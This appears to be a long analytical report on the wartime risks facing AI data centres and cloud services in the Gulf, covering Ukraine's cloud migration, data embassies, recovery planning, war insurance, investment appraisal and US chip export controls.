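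On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Liam Maxwell of AWS met Ukraine's ambassador in London. They listed the most essential data, including the population register, land ownership records and tax records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). AWS then sent three rugged storage devices from Dublin, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). The devices reached Kraków by Saturday morning and Ukraine by early Sunday, three days after the invasion began.

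Amazon says that by the fourth month of the war in Ukraine it had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. A 10-gigabit-per-second link running continuously would need about three months to carry that much. Other providers took part too, and Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* describes government systems running from data centres across Europe and credits the move with helping the state to keep working. Both companies sell cloud services, so they have an interest in presenting the migration favourably, but Ukraine's government did keep working.

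Banks needed separate permission, and on 8 March the central bank allowed them to use cloud servers in the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States, according to Cloudfresh's *21 Google Cloud Tool*. Interfax (2022) reported that by late June, 46 banks, about two-thirds of the total, had moved or copied data abroad. The central bank later drafted permanent rules for cloud use and took comments on them until January 2025, according to Chambers' *The National Bank of Ukraine to regulate the use of cloud technologies*.

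PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, moved its main data centre to AWS in less than 43 days, according to an AWS case study. It did this even though it had 4 petabytes of data and fewer than ten IT staff who knew how to build systems on AWS. It kept a full backup at its second data centre in Ukraine and moved that later.

Ukraine's banks got permission to keep data abroad 12 days after the invasion, and PrivatBank's move took about six weeks. A Gulf bank couldn't rely on having that long, because the first AWS zone in the UAE failed on the second day of the war. A regulator that wants banks to have a copy of their data abroad has to allow it before a war starts, early enough for them to make the copy in peacetime.

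At an AWS conference that November, Ukraine's digital minister said that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud". He was right about data centres in Ireland or Germany, which Russia was unwilling to attack, but the strikes on AWS showed that missiles and drones can destroy parts of a cloud within reach.

### Data embassies

Governments have an extra reason to hesitate about storing their registers abroad, because the host country's police or courts might seize them. Estonia dealt with this by signing a treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017 to create the legal framework for an Estonian data centre there (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi 7185*, 2025).

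Under the text published in ComplexDiscovery's *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022), Luxembourg supplies working premises for an agreed rent and must give Estonia's representative access to them. The "Inviolability" article protects the premises under rules modelled on those for embassies, which a host country's officials may not enter without permission. According to e-Estonia's *Data Embassy*, Estonia fully controls the site, which can run the state's most critical services as well as store backups.

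Estonia could have argued that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations already covered a server room. Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that it preferred not to test this in court. Monaco opened its own e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

The treaty protects the data from Luxembourg's authorities, while distance and Luxembourg's membership of NATO help protect it from an attacker. But if an enemy cut Estonia's cables, officials in Tallinn would find it hard to use the population register, even though the copy in Luxembourg was safe. A state therefore needs a copy at home for daily use as well as one abroad.

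Gulf governments have mostly used the idea of data embassies to attract foreign data. Bahrain's Legislative Decree 56 of 2018 lets foreign customers keep data in Bahraini data centres under the law of their own country. A draft Saudi law of April 2025 proposed data embassies for foreign states and companies. These arrangements can protect a customer from a local court order, but they put its data within range of Iranian missiles. To protect its own registers from those missiles, a Gulf state needs a treaty that lets it run a site in a distant country.

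### Copying a model, replacing its chips

AI developers can protect their models much more easily than their computing capacity. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a file from which training can resume. It holds the model's weights and the running averages used to adjust them, and takes up perhaps 14 bytes per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model that is 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can send abroad in about 19 minutes. If the developer starts a copy every hour, it loses at most about 80 minutes of training to a strike. The developer also has to copy the training data and software, and every extra copy of the checkpoint gives thieves another place to steal the weights.

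The developer then needs somewhere to resume training. If its surviving sites can spare a fifth as many chips as it lost, the last 60 days of a training run would take about 300 days. Keeping a second campus idle for this is rarely worthwhile. In the earlier example, it would mean spending another $10 billion to avoid part of an expected loss of $50 million a year.

A cheaper method is to keep every site busy but give each one some work that can wait. Suppose a company has five equal sites and uses 80% of each to serve customers and 20% for research. If it loses one site, it has to move customer work equal to 16% of its original total capacity. Pausing research at the other four frees exactly 16%. If it loses two sites in the same war, it has to move 32% and can free only 12%, so at least four of the five should be outside the region.

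### How long replacement takes

Waiting times for equipment change quickly, so owners should get written quotes from suppliers. As a rough starting point, they might allow 6 to 12 months for a large order of AI chips or for big chillers, and two to four years for a large power transformer. The International Energy Agency reported in early 2025 that buyers were waiting up to four years for large transformers. Chips for the Gulf may also need an export licence.

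The slowest essential part determines when the site reopens. New chips that arrive after nine months will sit idle if the substation needs another two years. A strike can also cause delays that suppliers don't include in their quotes. AWS said early on that recovery depended on coordinating with local authorities and making sure the buildings were safe for its staff.

A spare transformer is therefore worth buying for many sites. The $10 billion site in the earlier example earns $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Suppose a hit destroys its transformer, everything else takes nine months to repair, and a new transformer takes 30 months to arrive. A spare would save 21 months of income, or $3.5 billion. Even if the chance of such a hit is only 0.1% a year, the spare is worth $3.5 million a year on average, so one that costs $10 million pays for itself in about three years. The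 saving is smaller if the site can run on its own turbines or rent a mobile substation. The owner should store the spare well away from the original.

### Testing the recovery plan

The basic test is to restore the service from the distant copy without touching anything in the home region. The team times the restoration, checks how old the restored data is, and compares both figures with its targets. If the target was 24 hours and the restoration took 60, the plan has failed even if every file was recovered.

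A recovery test should block access to the home region because recovery tools often depend on that region. AWS lists its own backup, disaster-recovery, encryption-key and sign-in services among those disrupted in the UAE. If a team can still reach these services during the test, it may not notice that its backup can't be read without a key stored in Dubai. Some staff should also stay out of the test, since in a war they may be in a shelter or without a phone.

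Some organisations move all their work to a second region every few months and run it from there, because restoring one database doesn't show that the second site can carry the full load. This also tests whether the team can move the work back, including everything that changed in the meantime. AI developers can load a copied checkpoint on a different cluster, train for a few hours and check that the model's error keeps falling as it did before.

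The exercise should include the decision to switch. CME had a backup site during its 2025 cooling failure but didn't use it because it expected a short outage. AWS's first estimate in the UAE was also a matter of hours. A plan can avoid relying on such estimates by setting a deadline, for example moving the service once it has been down for two hours, whatever the latest estimate is. The exercise should start at three in the morning to test whether someone with the authority to order the switch can be reached by phone.

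## Insuring the risk and pricing it into investment

Backups and spare capacity protect customers, but someone still has to pay for damaged buildings and chips and for lost income. Insurers cover most fire and storm damage at data centres but much less war damage. Since March 2026, they have offered Gulf sites far smaller policies at far higher prices. The owner and its backers bear the remaining losses, so they need to account for them before they invest.

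### Why property policies exclude war

Insurers can cover fires cheaply because fires at different sites are mostly unrelated. If a company insures 1,000 buildings and each has a 0.1% chance of burning down in a year, it expects one fire a year and will see five or more in the same year only about once every 270 years. A war can damage hundreds of buildings in a week, and the premiums from the undamaged ones won't cover the claims.

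Most commercial property policies exclude damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, according to an article in Hart Energy (2026). The article suggests that owners in Gulf states that were not parties to the war could contest this exclusion by arguing that a strike on their building was a spillover attack rather than warlike action against them.

That argument looks weak for a case like AWS's. As quoted, the exclusion depends on who caused the damage and how, and Iran's IRGC claimed the strikes. Owners have a better chance with cyberattacks. Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record* cites a 2023 New Jersey appeal court decision that a standard war exclusion did not apply to a state-sponsored cyberattack on the drug company Merck. Insurers have since rewritten many of their clauses.

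### What political violence cover adds

Political violence insurance is specialist cover for damage from war, terrorism and unrest. A full policy covers all three, but many owners buy only part of it. An owner with terrorism cover alone could struggle to claim for damage from an Iranian drone. A claim for damage from a Houthi drone might lead to a dispute over whether an armed group's attack is terrorism or war. A full policy avoids most of that dispute. Lockton's *Political Violence Market Update 2026* warns that policies limited to sabotage and terrorism are now unlikely to cover some of the most common threats of recent years.

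Even a war policy may not cover every war. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) points out that some policies exclude conflicts between states, which would rule out the war Gulf owners are worried about. London insurers also commonly exclude any war between two of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, so an owner in Taiwan could lose its cover if the United States joined a war against China.

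Political risk insurance is a separate product that mainly covers what governments do to investors. Coppock (2026), an analyst at the insurance broker Marsh, lists confiscation, forced sale, cancelled licences and blocked currency transfers among the risks it covers. An owner who fears seizure needs this product, because a state that takes over a working campus causes no physical damage. Coppock also lists political violence and war, since some policies combine the two products, which helps explain why people confuse their prices.

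### Limits, deductibles and interruption

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, and its deductible is the first part of each loss, which the owner pays. With a limit of $100 million and a deductible of $5 million, the insurer pays $35 million if a drone destroys $40 million of chillers. If a hit costs $2.5 billion, as in the earlier example of a $10 billion site, the insurer pays $100 million, or 4% of the loss.

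Many insurance limits apply to the total claims for the year, so a second strike may bring no payment if the first used up the limit. A reinstatement clause restores the limit after a claim, often for an additional premium.

Sources seem to disagree about whether an insurer can cancel when a war starts. Morgan Lewis writes that war policies often allow cancellation at seven days' notice or less. According to the Oman Observer, the rating agency Moody's found that political violence policies usually last a year and generally have no cancellation clause. The accounts probably differ because short notice is normal for ships and aircraft, which supply many of Morgan Lewis's examples, but less common for buildings. Joe Peiser of the broker Aon told Hoffman that insurers had about $50 billion of war policies in force in the Middle East at premiums set before the war, which fits Moody's account.

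For a building, the bigger danger comes at renewal. A one-year policy bought the day before the war began expires in February 2027, and the insurer can then raise the price or refuse to renew, while the owner may still have 15 years of loan payments left.

Business interruption cover replaces lost income, but it normally requires physical damage, starts after a waiting period and stops after an agreed number of months. A site that earns $2 billion a year would use up a $100 million limit in 18 days of lost income, and AWS's Gulf regions have been impaired for more than nine months.

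The requirement for physical damage makes claims harder when an attack shuts down a data centre without hitting it. According to *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) by McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises policyholders, many data-centre losses will start with suppliers, such as a pipeline or power station, and disputes will be about how directly the policy requires the supplier to be connected to the site. The firm suggests arguing that a forced shutdown is itself a physical loss, but admits that the result depends on the policy's wording and local law. It's safer for the owner to settle this before signing, by asking the insurer to name the substation, gas pipeline and cable landing in the policy and to cover war damage to each.

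The owner should also ask about delays that the authorities cause, such as AWS's wait for permission to restore power after the first strike.

### Who bears an uninsured loss

| Party | What it can lose | What usually protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Its capital and future income | Insurance; state support |
| Lender | Whatever the damaged site can't repay | The owner's capital; first claim on insurance money; guarantees |
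| Tenant | Its computing service and any rent paid in advance | A right to stop paying or leave |
| Chip lessor | The chips | The lessee's duty to insure them or pay an agreed sum |
| Host state | Its investments and whatever it has guaranteed | Its reserves and taxes |

The owner's own money is lost first. In the earlier example, a hit costs $2.5 billion and the owner has put only $2 billion into the site. The lenders lose the other $500 million if they can claim only against the site. If the owner's parent company guaranteed the loan, the parent pays that amount instead.

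The contracts determine who has to pay, but that party may not have the money. A lessor may have a valid claim for the price of its chips against a company whose only asset has burned down. Morgan Lewis writes that lessors generally require lessees to name them on the war policy so that the insurer pays them directly. With a $100 million limit and $5 billion of leased chips, the policy would cover at most 2% of the chips' value.

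Data-centre owners carry part of this risk even in peaceful places. In *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test*, S&P Global Ratings analyst Delpuech (2026) expects them to keep bearing all or part of the cost of interruption and lost computer equipment. Delpuech estimates that a single large campus can have an insurable value of $20–30 billion, compared with typical limits of $5–10 billion for a bridge or tunnel.

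### The 2026 repricing

Insurers didn't expect this war. In October 2025, WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2026* (2025) predicted that political violence rates would stay flat or rise by up to 5%. On 4 March, three days after the first AWS strike, *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks* (Abbott, 2026) reported that political risk underwriters had stopped accepting new political violence risks in key Gulf states. By late March, insurers were selling this cover again, but in smaller amounts and on tighter terms, according to *Continued Middle East conflict drives ‘new equilibrium’ in terrorism and political violence* (Wells, 2026).

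The clearest prices come from Peiser's interview with Hoffman at the start of April. Before the war, $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year. By April it cost $5 million, 20 times as much. The most cover a developer could buy for one property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

S&P put the price of war cover for Gulf real estate higher than Aon did, at 6–8% of the property's value, compared with well below 1% in peacetime, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026). The S&P and Aon figures may not be comparable, since Aon's is a percentage of the policy limit rather than of the whole property's value.

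At these prices, full cover for the first phase of the UAE's AI campus isn't realistic. Insuring the whole $30 billion would cost $1.5 billion a year at 5%, and $1.8–2.4 billion at 6–8%. That is about as much as all the market's existing customers pay for war, terrorism and political violence cover, a worldwide total that *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a report by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, puts at $1.5–2 billion a year.

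Nobody was offering such a policy. The $100 million that Aon thought it could arrange is about 0.3 per cent of $30 billion, and even the $3 billion available before the war would have covered only a tenth.

Howden Re put the claims from the war at $2–3 billion by late May, more than a year's premium for the whole market. It called this the costliest event ever for this kind of insurance, although its chart shows a larger loss, $3.5 billion, from the 2019 riots in Chile. The big reinsurers, which insure the insurers, can afford the claims. Munich Re, for example, reported about €90 million. Cover is short mainly because insurers limit how much they will stake on one region in one war.

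Prices then began to ease for some buyers. Lockton's *PV INSURANCE MARKET UPDATE* (2026) described the market in June as "rebalancing", with customers who had bought at the peak expected to pay less and those with policies from before the war expected to pay more. Some insurers also provided new capital, including Hiscox, which set up a vehicle to write Middle East business outside its own balance sheet.

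An American AI campus would have gained little from this. Around the 1 July renewals, Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion* found that many reinsurers were refusing Middle East risks that involved Western interests or certain critical infrastructure. Underwriters were working from lists of Iranian targets that could change within 24 hours. They preferred single sites with small limits to large programmes covering many locations. A network of smaller data centres might be easier to insure than one 5 GW campus if its owner insured each site separately, but insurers would still add up their potential losses across the UAE.

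There appears to be no public price for war cover on a Gulf data centre in late 2026. Fighting resumed in July, after Lockton's update, and *Multiple fatalities reported as drones, missiles hit Saudi international airports* (Sellers, 2026) describes strikes that reportedly killed people in October. Much of June's easing has probably reversed, but it would still be wrong to treat the April figures as December's prices. A buyer therefore needs a firm quote that states the limit and how long the insurer will hold the price.

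### Figures that describe other insurance

Several published figures make the Gulf market look healthier than it is, because they describe other products, dangers or places.

- **A rise of 20–30%.** Willis' *Geopolitical instability, digital infrastructure are reshaping global insurance markets* (2026) gives this as the most that political risk insurance rates in Gulf countries would rise. WTW, which owns Willis, forecasts that product separately from political violence. Expropriation and currency cover had no reason to become 20 times dearer because of drones.

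- **$3.5 billion for one data centre.** Aon reached this limit in April, according to InsurTech Insights' *$3.5bn Aon expands data centre insurance programme capacity amid AI boom*. The programme covers construction, delays, property damage and interruption, with smaller limits for cyberattacks and liability, and the description doesn't mention war. Peiser promoted it in the same month that he put Gulf war cover at $100 million.

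- **$2.7 billion for construction.** Araullo, in *Marsh expands data centre insurance facility to $2.7 billion*, lists the places where Marsh offers this: Britain, the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

- **$15 billion for large data centres.** InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026) reports this estimate by Willis of what the whole world market could offer for large data-centre risks in general.

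- **$1–4 billion per site for terrorism.** Marsh gives this range in a report on terrorism insurance, where an American government scheme helps to keep the market stable.

- **7.5–10% for ships.** S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026) reports that war premiums for the Strait of Hormuz rose to this share of a ship's value in July, from 1–3% a few weeks earlier. Ships usually pay for a single voyage or about a week, so the rate isn't comparable with an annual premium on a building. It does show how quickly prices can climb when fighting resumes.

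The large general insurance limits don't cover everything, even where there is no war. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in November that up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured.

### Why a premium is not a probability

A premium covers expected claims, the insurer's costs and profit, and the capital it must hold in case a war damages many buildings at once, so a 5% premium does not imply a 5% annual chance of attack.

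The chance of a hit implied by a premium also depends on the policy's limit. Suppose an insurer expects to pay out half its premiums in claims. If the limit is so small that any hit would use it up, an annual premium of 5% of the limit implies a 2.5% annual chance of a hit. If the limit covers the full value of the site and a hit would destroy 15% of that value, the same 5% premium implies a chance of about 17%.

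The price of war risk cover can rise even when the danger has not changed, because capacity is limited. Lockton's *Market Squeeze* explains that reinsurers set a fixed total for the war risk they will accept. As more customers apply, the remaining capacity becomes more expensive, and new customers may pay more than long-standing ones. Losses in Ukraine can also raise prices in the Gulf, because the same reinsurers cover both.

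Competition among insurers can lower prices and make a risk look smaller than it is. Risk & Insurance's *Crisis Management Teams Navigate Surge in Threats as Terrorism Insurance Prices Fall* reports that terrorism cover in the United States became cheaper because more insurers wanted to sell it. Claims Journal's *Buyer’s Market* (2026) adds that the low prices don't necessarily reflect a smaller threat.

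Insurance prices in the Gulf before the war were almost certainly too low. If all $50 billion of the region's policies had been priced at Aon's old rate of 0.25%, insurers would have collected $125 million a year. Claims of $2–3 billion would equal 16 to 24 years of those premiums, though one bad year doesn't prove that a price was wrong.

An owner can still compare a quote with its own estimate. In the earlier example, the site had a 20% chance of being hit in a year of war, so a $100 million policy would pay out $20 million on average and cost $5 million at April's rate. An owner who trusts that estimate should buy all the cover on offer, but should also ask why insurers would sell at that price, since they may know something about the site's defences that the owner doesn't.

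### How the remaining risk enters an investment

An investor values a project by estimating its income in each future year and discounting that income, which means reducing its value because money is worth more today than later. The discount rate is the annual return the investor requires. At 8%, $108 million next year is worth $100 million now.

The simplest way to include attack risk is to subtract each year's expected loss from that year's income.

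Many investors raise the discount rate instead, which can give the same answer. If a project has a 2% chance each year of being destroyed without compensation, its expected income shrinks by 2% a year. Discounting that shrinking income at 8% gives the same value as discounting the full income at about 10.2%. But a higher rate is a clumsy way to account for the risk of war, because it reduces distant income most, while the danger in the Gulf is probably greatest in the next year or two.

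An investment appraisal can count the same loss twice without anyone noticing if an engineer deducts attack losses from the forecast and the finance department then applies its standard discount rate for a risky country. Deducting both the insurance premium and the full expected loss also double counts, because the insurer would pay part of that loss.

An investor who has already deducted the expected loss can reasonably also raise the discount rate, if the increase covers a risk that the deduction leaves out. A Gulf war would probably hurt the investor's other Gulf assets at the same time, and the expected loss, which is an average, doesn't capture that. The increase should be smaller than a full country premium, and the investor should be able to explain what it covers.

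Political risk insurance can lower the country risk premium. Coppock presents modelling by S&P Global of projects in three countries. In Ghana, insurance cut the premium from 6.3% to 2.2% and turned the project from a loss into a profit. In Indonesia, where the risk was already lower, the premium fell only from 1.8% to 1.1%. Marsh sells this insurance, and the slides don't show what the policies cost. They support the idea that insurance can make a project worth financing, but they don't cover a Gulf country or give an estimate for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

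Lenders also set insurance conditions. Allianz's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) quotes the head of its commercial arm saying that comprehensive insurance has become a prerequisite for financing many large AI projects. Middle East Insurance Review reports that lenders want coverage limits equal to the full construction cost, although the largest probable loss is much lower.

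A loan agreement may also require continuous war cover. Morgan Lewis warns that a borrower can break this term without suffering any damage if its insurer cancels or narrows the policy. The lender might then demand early repayment. A borrower in the Gulf should ask for wording that requires war cover only when it is available at a reasonable price, and for time to replace a lost policy.

The lender may want to lend less in return. If it cuts the loan on the $10 billion site from $8 billion to $5 billion, the owner has to find another $3 billion. If loans cost 6% a year and the owner's capital costs 12%, replacing the debt adds $180 million a year, more than three times the site's peacetime expected loss of $50 million. The true cost is somewhat lower, because the owner's capital is safer in a project with less debt and its providers may accept a lower return.

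Contracts with tenants and suppliers also allocate the risk. A force majeure clause excuses a party from its duties when an event such as war prevents it from performing them. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reported in September that negotiators were examining these clauses much more closely. The parties need to decide whether a tenant keeps paying rent while the site is shut, when it may leave, and whether a war already under way at signing still counts as unforeseen. A tenant that must keep paying during a closure will presumably demand lower rent.

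### An exposed site against a safer one

The figures in this comparison are invented, except the values given earlier for the example site. The exposed site costs $10 billion to build and earns $2 billion a year after running costs. The safer site costs $11 billion to build, and its electricity costs about 4 cents more per kilowatt-hour, which for a site of this size reduces income by roughly $100 million a year. Both sites run for ten years, and the investor requires an 8% return.

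The exposed site has a 100% chance of conflict in the first year, 50% in the second and 10% in each of the remaining eight. In a year of conflict, it has a 20% chance of a hit that costs $2.5 billion.

| | Exposed site | Safer site |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of ten years' income | $13.4bn | $12.7bn |
| Cost to build | $10.0bn | $11.0bn |
| Net value before attacks | $3.4bn | $1.7bn |
| Value today of expected attack losses | $0.9bn | close to zero |
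| **Net value** | **$2.5bn** | **$1.7bn** |

On these figures, the exposed site is the better investment, even though it opens during a war. It remains better as long as the average chance of a hit is below about 10% a year. If the war lasted all ten years, the chance would be 20% a year and the exposed site's net value would fall below $0.1 billion.

An investor can account for the attack risk by raising the exposed site's discount rate from 8% to 9.6% or by deducting the attack losses. Either method lowers the site's net value to $2.5 billion. Using both counts the risk twice, which lowers the value to $1.6 billion and leads the investor to pick the safer site by mistake.

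Delays matter about as much as the attacks do. If a slow grid connection delayed the safer site by a year and building costs stayed the same, the site's net value would fall by $0.9 billion.

The exposed site is better on average, but some investors shouldn't rely on that average. The site has roughly a 40% chance of being hit at least once in the ten years, and an early hit could bankrupt an owner with only $2 billion of its own money in the project. The safer site is probably the right choice for that owner, unless someone else agrees to take the loss.

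### State guarantees and public insurers

A host state can take on that loss with a guarantee. In Israel, for example, a government scheme is set to cover property insurance losses that result directly from the war (Carrier Management, 2026). In the comparison above, a full guarantee would be worth $0.9 billion to the exposed site's owner. If the state charges nothing for it, taxpayers subsidise the owner by that amount, and developers have less reason to harden the site or build elsewhere. The state can limit both effects by charging a premium and leaving the owner a large deductible.

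A guarantee is worth only what the state can pay when it is called. A war that hits a Gulf campus may also close the Strait of Hormuz and cut the state's oil income. The UAE and Qatar have large reserves, so losing that income would matter less for them than for Bahrain. A private lender might still want the guarantee backed by assets held abroad.

Public insurers outside the region are another possibility. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, insures cross-border investments in developing countries against war, expropriation, blocked transfers and broken government contracts. Because it covers foreign investors, it generally wouldn't insure a building that Emirati companies paid for, though an American partner might seek cover for its own share.

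The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) offers similar cover for investments in emerging markets. Its main purpose is to support development in poorer countries, so investments in the rich Gulf monarchies may not be eligible.

In March the DFC announced $20 billion of insurance for ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and by 3 April it and the insurer Chubb had raised the total to $40 billion, according to Browne Jacobson. The scheme shows that the US government can create war cover within weeks when it wants trade to continue. Data centres can't use it, though, and there appears to be no equivalent for American compute in the Gulf.

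### What investors have done since March

Most of the public decisions, including those of Khazna, Humain and Brookfield, are to continue. Law360 reported in September that the war had not stopped data-centre investment in the region. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Technology executives have reasons to say this in public regardless of their plans.

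The UAE is reportedly redesigning its largest data-centre campus. AWS is replacing its damaged equipment, but many of its customers have left, which was easier for them than for AWS because they had no buildings there to give up.

Some international investors are reportedly waiting, but a developer that drops a site before announcing it leaves no public record. Publicly known decisions therefore probably make investors look more confident than they are.

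The projects that continued also rely heavily on Gulf state funds. These funds can absorb large losses and want an AI industry at home, which a safer site in Europe wouldn't give them. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence that the risk would be acceptable to a private owner who borrowed 80% of the money and could buy only $100 million of war cover.

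## What export controls and alignment protect, and what they do not

The US government uses export controls to keep advanced chips away from China and other rivals, and it has begun to control who may rent them as well. Even a Gulf fund that could absorb the loss of a data centre needs American permission to fill one with chips. Neither export controls nor alignment would have stopped the drones that hit AWS in March, though people often mention both when they discuss whether AI in the Gulf is secure.

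### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. A sale of advanced chips goes through four steps.

1. **The seller works out whether it needs a licence.** This depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The buyer's parent company matters too. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May that sellers need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary wherever it operates.

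2. **The seller applies to BIS.** BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. It then approves the sale, refuses it or approves it with conditions.

3. **The seller and buyer meet the conditions.** These mostly concern who gets to use the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives an example from January, when BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The conditions include independent testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

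4. **BIS looks for breaches.** The Commerce Department alone is responsible for investigating them, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Sellers must keep records for five years. BIS also posts officers abroad, including in the UAE, who can visit a site and check that the chips are there.

Sellers get their licences before delivery, but a buyer can divert chips afterwards. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in AI chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have gone to China.

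A strike on a data centre would make chip diversion harder to detect. Suppose a hall with 10,000 chips burns down and the owner reports them all destroyed. If the owner had secretly sold 500 a week earlier, an inspector could find out only by sorting through the wreckage, and the building might be unsafe to enter for months.

### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. BIS decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule narrows that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

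Under the rule, a seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to those companies' subsidiaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson describes the rule more narrowly, as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

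The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, as do three or four of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks. A 200 MW site could hold more than a thousand such racks, so a Gulf operator could cross the threshold by renting well under 1% of the site's capacity to one Chinese group.

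BIS combines data centres that share work over a network when it applies its licensing threshold. If the UAE splits its 5 GW campus into several connected sites, it will gain some protection against drones but no extra allowance for serving Chinese customers. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

### The Gulf rules since 2024

In September 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. Once BIS has vetted a site, sellers can ship chips there without a licence for each order. Applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and network security, and accept inspections.

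In its last week, the Biden administration replaced much of this with a worldwide system, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule exempted close allies from most restrictions and put the Gulf states in a middle group. It also created the first export controls on model weights and set baseline security duties for validated data centres, due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the security duties never took effect. In November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights.

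For a while, the Gulf's AI companies relied on individual licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, if they met security and reporting conditions that it did not publish. That many chips fill about 490 racks, cost roughly $1.5 billion at Epoch AI's price, and need at least 50 MW of power. Each licence therefore covered only a small part of what the two companies plan to build.

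In February 2026 the administration drafted a new rule for larger exports and then withdrew it. Reuters saw a document in which officials considered allowing sales of 200,000 chips or more only if the buyer's country invested in American data centres or gave security guarantees. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration.

The UAE got its own rule on 10 July 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) has the full text. Sellers can now send advanced chips without a licence to three groups of recipients in the UAE:

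- government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or has to ask BIS for approval, and the Commerce Secretary must decide on approval requests within 30 days. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) objects to press reports that chips for the UAE are now "licence-free". The objection is right about the country as a whole, but approved recipients do get chips without a licence. They must still follow the November rule on remote access, because their approval does not override that part of the regulations.

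There appears to be no similar rule for Saudi Arabia, so Humain's suppliers still need licences, but the company is growing anyway. By the end of August it was running AMD chips for customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it agreed to add 84 MW of Nvidia systems, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

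These rules are based on the risk of diversion, which has little to do with the risk of attack. In November BIS began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Secretary had judged to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt. A Singaporean company now needs a licence to put chips in Singapore, but G42 needs no licence to put the same chips near an air base that Iran has attacked. Developers who want to move projects from the Gulf to Southeast Asia, as some analysts suggest, may find it harder to get chips.

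### What the rules require at the site

| Measure | Physical security conditions | Danger they address |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre programme, 2024 | Applicants describe their site security and accept inspections | Theft and diversion |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Baseline security duties, never enforced | Theft of chips and model files; diversion |
| G42 and Humain licences, 2025 | Unpublished | Unknown |
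| UAE rule, July 2026 | None | – |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Mainly customer checks | Remote misuse |

None of the published conditions deals with attack from the air. The closest is a passage in the UAE rule that lets the eight American companies import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centres. These cameras can help guards spot intruders at night, and perhaps drones, but the rule doesn't require companies to buy them. The "security guarantees" in the withdrawn draft could have meant almost anything from customer checks to air defence.

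This gap exists because BIS wants to keep chips from helping America's rivals, and rivals can't use a chip that a drone has destroyed.

### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can't visit every rack, so some researchers want to verify chips' locations remotely. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that takes that long has come from at most 100 km away. Over a faster radio link, the limit is 150 km. If a server in Abu Dhabi received a reply that quickly, the chip could not be in mainland Iran, some 250 km away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer.

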